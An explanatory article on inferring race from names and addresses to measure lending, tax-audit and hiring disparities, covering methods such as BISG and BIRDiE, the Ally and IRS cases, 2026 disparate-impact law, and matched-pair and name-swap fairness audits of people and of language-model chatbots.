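In North Carolina, the true difference in Democratic registration between Black and white voters was 54.6 points. Weighting gave 24.1, while BIRDiE's preferred version gave 48.5, reducing the error by 80%. A version of BIRDiE that treated each area separately gave 47.9. Across all parties and racial groups, BIRDiE's error was about a third of thresholding's and a quarter of weighting's. The improvement was mainly for white and Black voters, who made up most of the sample. For Hispanic, Asian and Native American voters, all the methods had fairly small errors of about the same size.

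An error of 6 points is still large for a method that returns a single number. A confidence interval based on sampling error alone would have been very narrow and excluded the true value. McCartan and colleagues expect small violations of the assumptions to matter more than sampling error in large datasets.

McCartan and colleagues' main assumption was that surname is unrelated to party among people of the same race in the same area. To check it, they divided surnames into nine groups by likely origin, using birthplaces from the 1930 census and a list of Asian surnames. The groups were still correlated with party after accounting for race and area. People with names such as Smith, Williams and Brown were less likely to be Democrats than the model predicted, and people with names common among later European immigrants were more likely. However, most of these correlations were only around 0.01,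 and refitting a county-level model to allow for the surname groups changed registration rates by 1 point on average and by 3.6 points at most.

McCartan and colleagues concluded that violations of the assumption were probably minor, but the headline estimate was still 6 points off, so passing this check does not rule out an error of that size. The remaining error could come from BISG's probabilities or from differences between surnames that nine broad groups don't capture. They advise analysts to check their results against a small, high-quality random survey that records race. If an auditor can get such a survey, it is worth using even when the file has millions of records.

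### When the name itself matters

BIRDiE fails if decision-makers respond to names. A hiring manager may treat two applicants of the same race differently because one has a foreign-sounding surname. A political campaign may use surnames to decide which voters to contact, which would affect who turns out.

Suppose the lender in the town's high-income neighbourhood looks only at surnames and approves 71% of people with one and 75% of people with the other, whatever their group. Group a's true approval rate there is then (0.9 × 71 + 0.5 × 75) / 1.4 = 72.4%, and group b's is 74.3%. The gap is about 2 points in group b's favour, but BIRDiE would still report 10. Weighting by surname and neighbourhood recovers both true rates exactly. The same file therefore supports two different answers, and the auditor has to know something about how the lender makes decisions to choose between them. If loan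 officers never see the applicant's name, BIRDiE's assumption is easier to defend.

Surnames can also be related to outcomes even when no one looks at them. In the Paycheck Protection data, Asian surnames were probably related to outcomes through country of origin. First names are even riskier, because parents choose them and the choice is related to social class. Adding first names can make a proxy more accurate but BIRDiE's assumption less believable.

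For cases where surname and outcome remain related within a racial group, Chasalow and colleagues derived the error in estimates that label each person. The error depends on the outcome rate for each surname within each race, which an auditor without race data doesn't have.

McCartan and colleagues also applied BIRDiE to 17.1 million American tax returns for 2019. They estimated that 10.6% of white filers claimed the mortgage interest deduction, compared with 6.5% of Black filers, 4.6% of Hispanic filers and about 12% of Asian filers. The tax authority does not record race on returns, so nobody can check these estimates directly, and the one for Asian filers probably deserves the most caution.

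### A simpler version for lenders

Fisher and colleagues adapted the idea for credit in 2025. They replaced the Bayesian model with two standard tools, ordinary least squares and maximum likelihood, which a bank's analysts are more likely to know. Least squares regresses approval on the racial probabilities, and the coefficients give each group's approval rate. Maximum likelihood finds the rates, between 0% and 100%, that make the observed decisions most probable.

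The basic version assumes that, within a racial group, approval is unrelated to both surname and address. This is stronger than BIRDiE's assumption, which lets approval vary by area. The basic version's assumption will often be false, because lenders consider income and income varies by area. With neighbourhood as the only proxy, least squares estimates the town's approval rates as 107.5% for group a and −7.5% for group b, the same 115-point gap as before. Maximum likelihood estimates them as 100% and 0%.

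Fisher and colleagues tested this weakness in a simulation by raising or lowering approval rates in one area regardless of race. Least squares was more sensitive to the change than weighting or thresholding, and a shift of about 30 points was enough to make it the least accurate. They also cite a 2021 simulation by Richard Pace, in which a similar regression appeared unbiased when the lender charged a fee based on race but was badly off when the fee depended on the income of the applicant's neighbourhood. This suggests the method is better suited to finding disparate treatment than to measuring a gap that comes from neutral-looking rules.

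When address affects approval, they propose calculating the probabilities from surnames alone. The assumption then has to hold only for surnames, but the estimates are less precise. They recommend checking the condition number, which measures how much small changes in the approvals could change the estimated rates. In their mortgage data, it was between 6 and 10 with surname and address, and between 19 and 36 with surname alone.

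The mortgage data covered 54,248 applications in the Los Angeles area in 2023. Black applicants' approval rate was 86.9% of white applicants'. In estimating this ratio, weighting with standard probabilities was typically off by 10.6 percentage points, and least squares by 2.2.

Two features of the test favour the method. Public mortgage records contain no surnames, so Fisher and colleagues drew one at random for each applicant according to race. Surname therefore had no connection with approval within a race, which made half of the assumption true by construction. The version with an error of 2.2 points used both a better estimator and better racial probabilities, so the comparison does not separate their effects. Hispanic people were 45% of the area's population but 17% of the applicants, and adjusting for applicants' incomes brought the expected Hispanic share down to 26%. An examiner could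 make the same adjustment wherever a lender records income, and it would help with any of the estimators. All three authors list Stratyfy, a New York company, as an affiliation, and an independent test on real surnames would be useful.

### Uncertainty in the proxy itself

Analysts usually calculate confidence intervals for proxy estimates as if the proxy probabilities were exact. But those probabilities are also estimates, and different data would have produced slightly different ones. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (Lu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called the dual bootstrap to include this source of error.

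An ordinary bootstrap measures sampling error by imitating it. The computer draws a new loan file at random from the old one, so that some applicants appear twice and others not at all, and recalculates the gap. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms a confidence interval. The dual bootstrap also redraws the data behind the proxy. In each round it

1. draws a new version of the dataset that links the proxy to the group;
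2. fits the proxy model again on that dataset;
3. draws a new version of the audit file;
4. applies the new model to the new file and calculates the weighted gap.

Lu and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation where they knew the true gap. A 95% interval should contain that gap 95% of the time.

| Records behind the proxy | Records in the audit file | Ordinary bootstrap contains the truth | Dual bootstrap contains the truth |
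|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 81% | 91% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 54% | 94% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 86% | 87% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 83% | 94% |

Enlarging the audit file made the ordinary bootstrap worse, because its intervals narrowed while the errors in the proxy stayed the same size. The dual bootstrap also fell short when the audit file was small, because bootstraps generally need a fair amount of data.

BISG needs a special version because the Census Bureau doesn't publish the individual survey answers behind its area figures. Lu and colleagues draw new area figures from a bell curve, using the Bureau's published margins of error. In simulations of the whole United States, this hardly changed the standard errors for most groups, because BISG is a rigid formula that relies on millions of records.

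American Indians and Alaska Natives were an exception. Their standard error fell from 0.18 to 0.11. The census survey includes none of them in most small areas, so ordinary BISG gives everyone there a zero probability of belonging to the group. The dual bootstrap allows for the chance that the survey missed some, which brings more people into the estimate. This helped in the simulation because everyone's outcome came from the same distribution. With real outcomes, the extra people could just as easily make the estimate less certain.

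More flexible proxies are themselves more uncertain. Lu and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on the records of 80,000 primary-care patients to predict race, then used it to estimate how common asthma, obesity and diabetes were in each racial group among another 20,000. For white, Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, the two bootstraps gave nearly identical intervals. For the smallest groups, the dual bootstrap's intervals were up to twice as wide. The difference almost disappeared when every group was equally represented in the training data, so auditors who can choose whom to label should include extra members of small groups.

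None of this corrects bias. Lu and colleagues assume that the same-proxy covariance is zero, which makes weighting right on average, and conclude that for BISG "bias, not variance, is likely the predominant source of error". If the town's lender had 10,000 applicants in each neighbourhood, the ordinary 95% interval around the weighted estimate would run from 17.9 to 18.9 points. Allowing for errors in the census figures would widen it slightly, but the true gap of 10 points would still be far outside it.

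## How proxy estimates became findings in car lending and tax audits

In December 2013, two federal agencies used inferred race to obtain $98 million from Ally, one of the largest American car lenders. Ten years later, a team of economists used inferred race to show that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at several times the rate of everyone else. Critics disputed the first estimate for years, while the IRS soon accepted much of the second. The two proxies were similar, but the economists did more to establish how large the error in theirs could be.

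### What the agencies calculated about Ally

Ally made most of its car loans through dealers. A dealer sent in an application, and Ally replied with a "buy rate", the lowest interest rate at which it would normally finance that borrower. The dealer could then charge the borrower a higher rate, and Ally paid the dealer out of the extra interest. The consent order from the CFPB (2013) calls the difference between the two rates the dealer markup. Ally capped the markup at 2.5 percentage points on loans of up to 60 months and 2 points on longer ones.

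The agencies sensibly compared markups instead of total interest rates. The buy rate already reflected the borrower's credit risk, so risk was a weaker explanation for any gap in markups.

The CFPB and the Justice Department calculated BISG probabilities for Ally's borrowers and used them directly in their statistical models. They concluded that Black borrowers paid 0.29 percentage points more in markup than similar white borrowers, Hispanic borrowers 0.20 points more, and Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers 0.22 points more. The advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform said in *Ally Settlement* (2014) that about 100,000 Black borrowers were affected. The CFPB gave a total of over 235,000 for all three groups in *Ally to repay $80 million to consumers it discriminated against*. Ally agreed to pay $80 million in damages, or about $340 for each of those 235,000 borrowers, and an $18 million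 penalty. It did not admit wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the method.

The linear estimator uses the race probabilities directly in a plain regression. It overstates a gap if, among people of the same race, those whose names and addresses look more typical of a minority also pay more. That could easily happen with car loans, because dealers differ in how much they charge and in who lives nearby.

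Even perfect records of race would not have settled whether to measure disparities within each dealer or across all of them. The law firm Goodwin noted in *CFPB and DOJ Enter Into First Joint Fair Lending Consent Order* (2013) that the agencies alleged disparities "at the nationwide, portfolio level", across all of Ally's dealers together. Suppose two dealers have 100 customers each, and one adds 1.5 points to every loan while the other adds 0.5. Group b makes up 60 of the first dealer's customers and 20 of the second's, and group a makes up the rest. Group b's average markup is then (60 × 1.5 + 20 × 0.5) / 80 = 1.25 points, and group a's is (40 × 1.5 + 80 × 0.5) / 120 = 0.83 points. The gap is 0.42 points, larger than any the agencies alleged, although each dealer charges all its customers the same markup.

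A gap like this could be illegal only as disparate impact, and the policy responsible would be the lender's decision to let dealers set markups. The dispute over Ally was therefore about both statistics and which differences should count under the law.

### Tests on loans with known race

The American Financial Services Association, a trade group for lenders, paid the consultancy Charles River Associates to examine BISG. In a 2014 report, the consultants tested it on mortgages, where lenders record race. With an 80% cutoff, BISG correctly identified fewer than a quarter of Black borrowers. Adding up the probabilities overestimated the number of Black borrowers by 41%, about twice the error in the CFPB's own mortgage test. The consultants also found that BISG exaggerated gaps between groups in the mortgage data. A 2018 academic study of mortgages by the economist Yan Zhang also found exaggerated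 gaps.

The widely noted finding about the cutoff has little bearing on the Ally estimate, because the agencies did not use a cutoff to calculate the gaps. The overcount is more relevant, though it doesn't show that the agencies exaggerated the gap per borrower. Suppose 10,000 members of a group each pay 0.30 points more than other borrowers, and every probability of belonging to the group is 20% too high. The agencies would count 12,000 members. But if the probabilities are otherwise accurate, multiplying them all by 1.2 flattens the regression line, and the estimated gap falls to 0.30 / 1.2 = 0.25 points. The overcount therefore inflates the number of victims and understates the harm to each one, but the total harm, borrowers multiplied by gap, is 3,000 in both cases. Real errors are less uniform, so the total can also be wrong, but nobody can tell in which direction from the overcount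 alone.

The critics' best evidence is the finding that BISG exaggerated gaps in mortgages, but that is a different market from car lending. A mortgage lender's decision depends heavily on income, which varies by neighbourhood, whereas a car dealer who sets a markup can see the customer.

The CFPB's paper on the method, published earlier in 2014, had suggested that BISG overcounted minorities among mortgage applicants because applicants differ from the general population. A later defence of BISG, the Chicago Fed's *Evidence of Racial Discrimination in the $1.4 Trillion Auto Loan Market* (2023), summarises research by the economist Lanning on millions of car loans from the CFPB's files. More than 90% of American households own a car, and rates of ownership and borrowing look similar across racial groups, so Lanning argues that car borrowers resemble the general population that BISG describes.

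Lanning used BISG to estimate that Black borrowers paid 0.21 points more in markup than white borrowers. The most common markup was zero for white borrowers and the full 2 points for Black borrowers. Negotiating skill did not seem to explain the gap, because Black and white customers paid almost the same price for the same model of car. The gap ranged from 0.40 points in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi to −0.12 points in the Pacific states, where Black borrowers paid less.

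Lanning's argument helps with the overcount, since a proxy built from the general population should give a more accurate count of car borrowers than of mortgage applicants. It doesn't address dealers who charge everyone more, because even when the count of Black borrowers is exactly right, a neighbourhood's high prices can still look like an effect of race. Neither side checked the markup gap on car loans where the borrower's race was known, which would have come closest to settling the matter. Several southern states record race on their voter rolls, so it might have been possible to match a sample of Ally's borrowers to them.

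Republican staff on the House Financial Services Committee argued in 2015 that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had known its method overcounted minorities. In 2018 Congress repealed the Bureau's guidance on car lending, but the Ally settlement remained in place.

### A range for tax audits

The tax-audit study first appeared in 2023 and came out in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. Elzayn led both this study and the work on bounds in the previous section, with different but overlapping teams. The IRS doesn't ask taxpayers their race and doesn't use race to choose whom to audit. The tax-audit team, which included Treasury economists, had data on about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits, or about one audit for every 190 returns. They estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and address.

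The audit rate for Black taxpayers was 0.81 percentage points above the rate for everyone else by the weighted estimate, and 1.34 points above it by the linear estimate. These differences are large because audits are rare. They imply that the IRS audited roughly 1.2% to 1.7% of Black taxpayers and about 0.4% of others. The published range is 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate for other taxpayers.

The team matched tax records to North Carolina's voter file and found that the same-proxy and same-group covariances were both positive there, so the true gap lies between the two estimates.

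Voters in one state are not a random sample of American taxpayers, so the two signs may not hold elsewhere. The lower limit of 2.9 depends only on the IRS auditing Black taxpayers more often than other people with the same proxy probability. If the other sign were wrong, the upper limit would fail, but the IRS would still have audited Black taxpayers at least 2.9 times as often as others. The finding would disappear only if the first covariance were negative across the country and large enough to cancel the whole 0.81 points.

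### Which audit rules produced the gap

A gap in audit rates could mean that one group underreports more tax. To examine this, the team used a programme of random IRS audits. These audits show what the agency would have found on returns it normally doesn't audit, so the researchers could simulate different ways of choosing whom to audit and compare the resulting audit rates.

Much of the gap in audit rates arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers. If the IRS had chosen returns to find as much underreported tax as possible, it would not have audited Black taxpayers at a higher rate. Some other rules, such as minimising the share of audits that end with no change to the tax bill, tended to raise their audit rate. Suppose one return has a 90% chance of a $1,000 error and another has a 50% chance of a $6,000 error. An agency that wants few fruitless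 audits would pick the first, although it could expect to recover $900 from it and $3,000 from the second.

Another such rule was to look for wrongly claimed credits instead of all underreported tax. This makes the IRS more likely to audit returns with a mistake about a dependent child than those with hidden business income. The audit rate for Black taxpayers also rose when the IRS limited its audits of more complicated credit claims, such as those with business income. These take more staff time than simple returns, which the agency can usually check by post.

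None of these rules mentions race. This part of the study also showed the IRS something it could change, which measuring the gap alone would not have done.

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote to the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's own early findings supported the conclusion that it might be auditing Black taxpayers at higher rates than expected from their share of the population. That September he announced a substantial cut in postal audits focused on the Earned Income Tax Credit and similar credits.

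### Who bears the remaining doubt

The regulators could in principle have reported a range for Ally too. The ratio of the weighted estimate to the linear one depends on how well the proxy predicts race, and in the tax study it was 0.81 / 1.34, or about 60%. If the Ally proxy had been equally good, and the model had been a simple regression with two groups, a linear estimate of 0.29 points would have come with a weighted estimate of about 0.175. Damages in proportion to the lower estimate would have been $48 million instead of $80 million. The lender bears the risk of error over that $32 million difference if the regulator claims the upper limit, and the borrowers bear it if the regulator claims the lower one.

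The tax researchers didn't face this choice, because even their lower limit was big enough to justify changing the audit rules, and nobody had to decide which taxpayers were Black. Ally's fund, however, had to pay individuals, so the uncertainty about each person's race mattered again.

The CFPB had announced that it and the Justice Department would identify victims from the loan data. According to *The Wall Street Journal* in 2015, borrowers with at least a 95% probability of belonging to one of the three groups were paid automatically, while those between 50% and 95% had to return a form confirming that they qualified. Most of the burden of proving eligibility therefore fell on minority borrowers with less typical names and addresses. In the CFPB's mortgage test, 61% of Black applicants had a probability below 80%, so many of Ally's Black borrowers probably had to come forward to be paid.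 The administrator eventually identified about 301,000 eligible borrowers and co-borrowers, according to Legal Newsline's *Ally Financial pays $80 million to consumers over discriminatory practices allegations*.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an archive of court cases, the settlement let Ally either monitor its future markups for disparities or move away from dealer markups altogether. The second option could have avoided the need to infer borrowers' race, because dealers would no longer be able to vary the price and there would be no markup disparities to check for.

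How accurate an estimate needs to be depends on how it will be used. A rough range may be enough to open a case or change a selection rule. Making a company pay a particular sum requires a narrower range, or at least an openly stated decision about which end of the range to use. It also requires some check of the method on cases where the answer is known.

### The law in late 2026

Federal agencies have since abandoned disparate impact, the legal theory behind much of the Ally case. The preamble to the CFPB's April 2026 rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), cites a Senate report from 1976, when Congress extended the Act to race. The report said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The Federal Reserve relied on this history when it put the effects test into Regulation B. The CFPB now points out that the Act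 lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other statutes. The Court has not decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims.

The new rule's commentary still covers neutral criteria that "function as proxies for protected characteristics", as the law firm Cullen and Dykman notes in *CFPB Issues Final Rule Amending Regulation B*. A lender that used zip codes as a stand-in for race could still break the law, and an examiner would need some estimate of race to investigate.

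The rule also has limited reach over car dealers, because Congress generally left the power to write rules for them with the Federal Reserve when it gave the CFPB responsibility for the Act. The Fair Housing Act separately covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that law in 2015.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Two fair-housing nonprofits and two consultancies sued in Washington, DC, on May 27. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they allege that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to the Act and beyond the Bureau's authority, and that it is invalid in any case because of the acting director's appointment. The National Urban League and its co-plaintiff sued in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29. Rouzer says their suit also challenges the rule's limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups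 and its narrower ban on discouraging applicants.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency that has brought several cases against car dealers, went further in August 2026. It promised in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* to stop pursuing disparate-impact claims "in any context". The Commission argues that the Act doesn't authorise them, though it acknowledges that some courts have disagreed. It also argues that the only reliable way for a business to avoid such claims is to balance its outcomes by race, which would itself be discrimination. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had read the Act the same way in June.

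The statement names BISG as one of several "dodgy statistical methodologies". Its more careful objection, which is fair, is that BISG adds a second inference. An agency already has to infer discrimination from a disparity, and with BISG it must first infer the disparity from names and addresses. But the same passage also lists as suspect a version of Fisher's exact test, a textbook method that uses recorded group membership. The Commission therefore seems to object to relying on statistical disparities as much as to inferring race.

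The statement doesn't ban anyone from using BISG, and by its own terms it doesn't bind the public or the Commission. The FTC will continue to bring disparate-treatment cases. It has dropped a discrimination charge against the dealer group Asbury for lack of evidence of disparate treatment. Along with the statement, it also announced that it had eased the obligations of the dealers Napleton and Passport under earlier settlements.

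Some states are moving the other way. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance that civil-rights protections in lending and other fields remain enforceable, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions, according to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026).

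### Rules on inferred race in Colorado and New York City

Colorado passed a law in 2021 barring insurers from using outside data and algorithms that unfairly discriminate by race. Its 2023 regulation for life insurers requires them to govern and document their models, including any testing for discrimination, but does not require them to infer anyone's race. A separate draft regulation, which the state's insurance division published in September 2023, would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race with BIFSG, the version of BISG that adds first names. A statistically significant gap in approval rates of 5 percentage points or more would have led to further tests of the insurer's data.

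In the town with two neighbourhoods, weighting was wrong by 8.4 points, so an error in the proxy could easily push an insurer over a 5-point line or make a real gap look smaller than 5 points. A false alarm would have led to more testing, which is much easier to justify than a fine. A missed gap is more worrying, because the draft would not have required an insurer below the line to investigate further.

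New York City took the opposite approach for hiring. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare selection rates by sex and race. The city agency in charge says in its guidance that auditors may not use inferred or imputed demographic data. They must leave out applicants whose sex or race is unknown and report how many there were.

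Auditing only the people who report their race avoids errors in the proxy but assumes that they resemble those who don't. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 report their race. Among those 600, it selects 120 of 400 in group a and 60 of 200 in group b, 30% of each, so the published audit would show no gap, with a note that 400 people were left out. Those 400 consist of 300 people from group a, of whom the tool selects 120, and 100 from group b, of whom it selects 10. Across all 1,000 applicants, the tool selects 34% of group a and 23% of group b.

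## Sending a signal of group membership instead of inferring it

Proxy estimates start with real applicants whose race nobody recorded. An auditor can avoid having to infer race by creating the applicants and choosing what signals their race. For example, the auditor can send two testers, one Black and one white, to ask the same bank for the same kind of loan, or send an employer similar applications under different names. Fair-lending agencies have long used this method, called matched-pair testing, alongside statistical analysis of loan files. But it doesn't measure the same thing as a proxy estimate, and a system can pass this kind of test while serving one group worse than another.

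### Fifty pairs of borrowers

The CFPB's *Matched-Pair Testing in Small Business Lending Markets* (2024) describes tests that the CFPB and the Justice Department ran in 2023 at 50 bank branches, chosen at random from those of 23 large banks. Half were in Fairfax County, Virginia, and half in Nassau County, New York. One Black and one white tester of the same sex visited each branch, several days apart. Both posed as well-qualified small-business owners who wanted to borrow less than $100,000. Their finances differed slightly, because identical stories might have made the staff suspicious. The differences favoured the Black tester, so they could not explain better treatment of the white one. Testers secretly recorded the visits and filled in a survey afterwards.

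Bank staff expressed interest in an application from 40% of white testers and 23% of Black testers, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases Study on Differential Treatment of Black and White Small Business* (2024). They mentioned products the tester had not asked for, such as business credit cards, to 59% of Black testers and 39% of white testers. The study also compared customer service and requests for financial information, but did not find that Black testers fared worse on either.

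An auditor with the bank's loan file would have seen none of this, because the visits ended before anyone applied. People whom staff discourage from applying never appear in the data that a proxy estimate uses.

### From pairs to an estimate

The basic calculation subtracts one tester's result from the other's in each pair and averages the differences. *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) used it on more than 8,000 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Each pair asked about a home the researchers had picked at random from recent advertisements. Black renters learned of 11.4% fewer available homes than equally qualified white renters, and Black buyers learned of 17.0% fewer.

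The housing group NLIHC reproduces the pair-level results. Agents told the white tester about more homes in 27.5% of the Black–white pairs, the Black tester about more in 18.5%, and both about the same number in 54%. Some of these differences are due to chance, since someone may have rented an apartment between the two visits, so the 27.5% is not a rate of discrimination. Turner and colleagues therefore emphasise the net figure, 27.5 − 18.5 = 9 percentage points, which they consider conservative because the subtraction also removes any cases in which agents deliberately favoured the Black tester.

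The standard error of the net figure depends on how often the two testers get different results:

standard error = √((0.275 + 0.185 − 0.09²) / number of pairs)

It is 2.1 points with 1,000 pairs but would be 9.5 points with 50, as in the bank study, so a study of that size can detect only large differences. The CFPB chose that sample size after an earlier study of small-business lending had found differences of 11 to 30 points.

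Researchers can randomly assign a name that signals race to a job application. They can't randomly assign race to a human tester, and two testers may differ in confidence or manner despite their training. Kline, Rose and Walters (2021), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications with randomised characteristics to 108 large companies. Because they assigned the names at random, the applications were otherwise alike on average, so they could estimate the effect of a name by comparing contact rates. Distinctively Black names reduced the probability of employer contact by 2.1 percentage points.

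Employers varied widely around this average. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating, using a method designed to limit false accusations to about 5% of those named. They found no significant average gap between men and women, but the gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so some companies apparently favoured men and others women.

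### The effect of a signal and the gap between groups

Write S for the signal and Y(S = a) for the decision an application would get if it carried group a's signal. Then

effect of the signal = average of Y(S = a) − Y(S = b) over the applications sent

Unlike the effect, which compares two versions of the same application, the gap compares two sets of people, who may also differ in income, address or what they ask for.

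The gap in a matched-pair test and the overall gap can have opposite signs. In the town with two neighbourhoods, the lender's approval rate is 10 points higher for group b within each neighbourhood but 10 points higher for group a overall. If the lender is reacting to group membership itself, matched pairs with the same address and income would show a 10-point preference for group b. Both figures are correct. The rival lender has no overall gap, yet matched pairs would show it favouring group b by about 15 points in the high-income neighbourhood and 29 in the low-income one.

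The effect also depends on which applications the auditor sends. The bank and housing testers were all clearly well qualified, and Turner and colleagues warn that their results do not reflect the typical minority homeseeker's experience. They cite earlier research in which less qualified testers faced more discrimination.

A test that changes only the user's name can miss a gap in error rates between groups. For example, a chatbot might ignore names but wrongly answer 15% of questions in a particular dialect, compared with 5% in standard English.

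| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users who write in the dialect | 5% | 60% |
| Wrong answers to users writing standard English | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong answers to users writing in the dialect | 15% | 15% |
| Wrong answers overall | 5.5% | 11% |

Changing the name on a question never changes the answer, so a name-swap audit finds an effect of zero, even though group b gets twice as many wrong answers. An audit that rewrites the same questions in the dialect finds an effect of 10 points. To calculate the gap between the groups, the auditor also has to know what share of each group writes in the dialect. Here the shares are 60% and 5%, so the gap is 10 × (0.60 − 0.05) = 5.5 points. If group b also asked harder questions, the gap would be larger, but neither audit would detect the increase.

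### What name swaps find in language models

In a 2024 OpenAI study, Eloundou and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same requests, taken from real conversations, under different user names and compared the answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) explains that using a language model to read the answers protected users' privacy. The researchers found no difference in the quality of the answers, and harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs. They acknowledged that swapping names cannot detect bias caused by a user's writing style or choice of topic, so ChatGPT could have behaved exactly like the invented chatbot and produced the same result.

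In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested newer models on decisions about other people. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They took 12 invented applications in each of three fields (hiring, lending and medical triage) and put 40 pairs of names on them. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between a minority group and white applicants remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

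In hiring, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than white applicants, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.092. They shortlisted 56% of applicants overall, and shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than white applicants, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. To check what size of disparity they could detect, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. They measured an added disparity of 0.5 standard deviations as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.1 from zero. The results are therefore good evidence against large effects of names on these five models, but weaker evidence against small ones.

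In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 24 versions of 17 models the same pain cases under eight patient identities (four races and two sexes). They either stated the patient's identity or signalled it through the patient's name. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction, and ratings of pain severity differed by less than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The results on opioids were less certain because an earlier part of the study, with only six cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

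The choice of model mattered much more. The white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the version. Differences in software and settings may explain some of this variation.

Young and Matthews also point out that a model often changes its answer when the prompt stays the same. They cite a study in which six clinical models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their decisions when researchers reran the same prompt. If an auditor swaps a patient's sex and 12% of decisions change, that means little if the model also changes 12% of its decisions when the prompt is unchanged. The auditor has to measure this background rate first, or check whether the changes go mostly in one direction.

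### What dialect audits find

*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) argues that audits of decisions about other people miss how a chatbot treats its own users. Dialect is especially relevant because users reveal it whenever they write.

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They used software to rewrite Amazon's published example questions in five dialects, and added variants with less punctuation or with typing errors, making 720 prompts. Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the standard versions.

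Much of the trouble came from leaving out the verb "to be", as African American and Singaporean English often do. When a question about a particular product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus failed on 6 of 108 prompts (6%). It failed on 25 of 36 (69%) when the verb was missing, usually by searching for other products instead of answering. Amazon could fix how Rufus handles the missing verb without knowing any customer's race.

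Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared several signals directly in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to GPT-5.2 and two smaller open models, Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B. They signalled that a user was Black or white with a first name, an explicit statement or earlier conversations with a real user. They also rewrote requests in African American English and compared the answers with those the models gave to the standard versions.

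Names and earlier conversations usually produced small differences between the groups, while dialect and explicit statements often produced larger ones. In 8 of the 9 combinations of model and task, at least two signals led to clearly opposite results about which group had the higher outcome. An auditor who used only one signal would have reached a different result from the majority of signals about a third of the time.

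### When the signal carries something else

A name can also suggest a person's age or social class. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, collected 300,000 responses in which six models chose between two first names to complete a sentence. The models' preferences depended most on the gender a name suggested, then on age, then on popularity, and least on race. An auditor who compares one typically Black name with one typically white name could therefore be measuring a preference for older names. Using several names per group reduces the influence of any one name. In Young and Matthews' smaller study, the one apparent pattern seemed to come from a single name. But if most of the names for one group also suggest a lower social class, adding more of them doesn't separate class from race.

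Dialect has the same problem. Harvey and colleagues examined a widely used set of tweets in African American English that crowdworkers had translated into standard English. The workers had removed swear words in more than 10% of pairs, so a model that responded badly to the original might have been reacting to the swearing. The software Harvey and colleagues used avoids this, but its output is not how real people write. They caution that their results show bias against text in a dialect, which is not quite the same as bias against the people who speak it.

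### When the signal goes unnoticed

A signal may also be too weak. Tonneau and colleagues asked each model to guess the user's race from the same prompts. The table gives the share of prompts signalling a Black user for which the model answered "Black". The ranges for names cover three lists.

| Signal | GPT-5.2 | Llama-3.1 8B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.3% | 99.4% | 65.1% |
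| First name | 8.6–35.6% | 4.7–11.2% | about 0% |
| Dialect | 9.7% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Earlier conversations | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

A model may decline to name a user's race and still respond to it, so these figures don't establish what the models inferred. But they make it harder to interpret a finding that names have no effect. Suppose a model gives wrong answers 10 percentage points more often to users it assumes are Black, but assumes this of only a fifth of users with typically Black names and none of the users with other names. Swapping names would then show a difference of only 2 points. That figure is accurate for users who reveal only their name, but much too low for those who mention their race. Studies with human testers have a similar problem. Turner and colleagues found more discrimination against minority testers whose race was easier to identify.

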